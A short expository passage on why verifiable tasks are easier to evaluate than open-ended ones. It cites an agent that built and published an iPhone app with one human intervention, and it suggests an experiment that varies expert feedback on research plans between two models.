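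Verifiable tasks also tend to be shorter than open-ended ones and to have a definition of success that somebody has already set. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of where it had stored some passwords. The job was long and messy, but its goal was clear from the start. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change only the training, for example by having experts grade thousands of research plans for one model and not for another.
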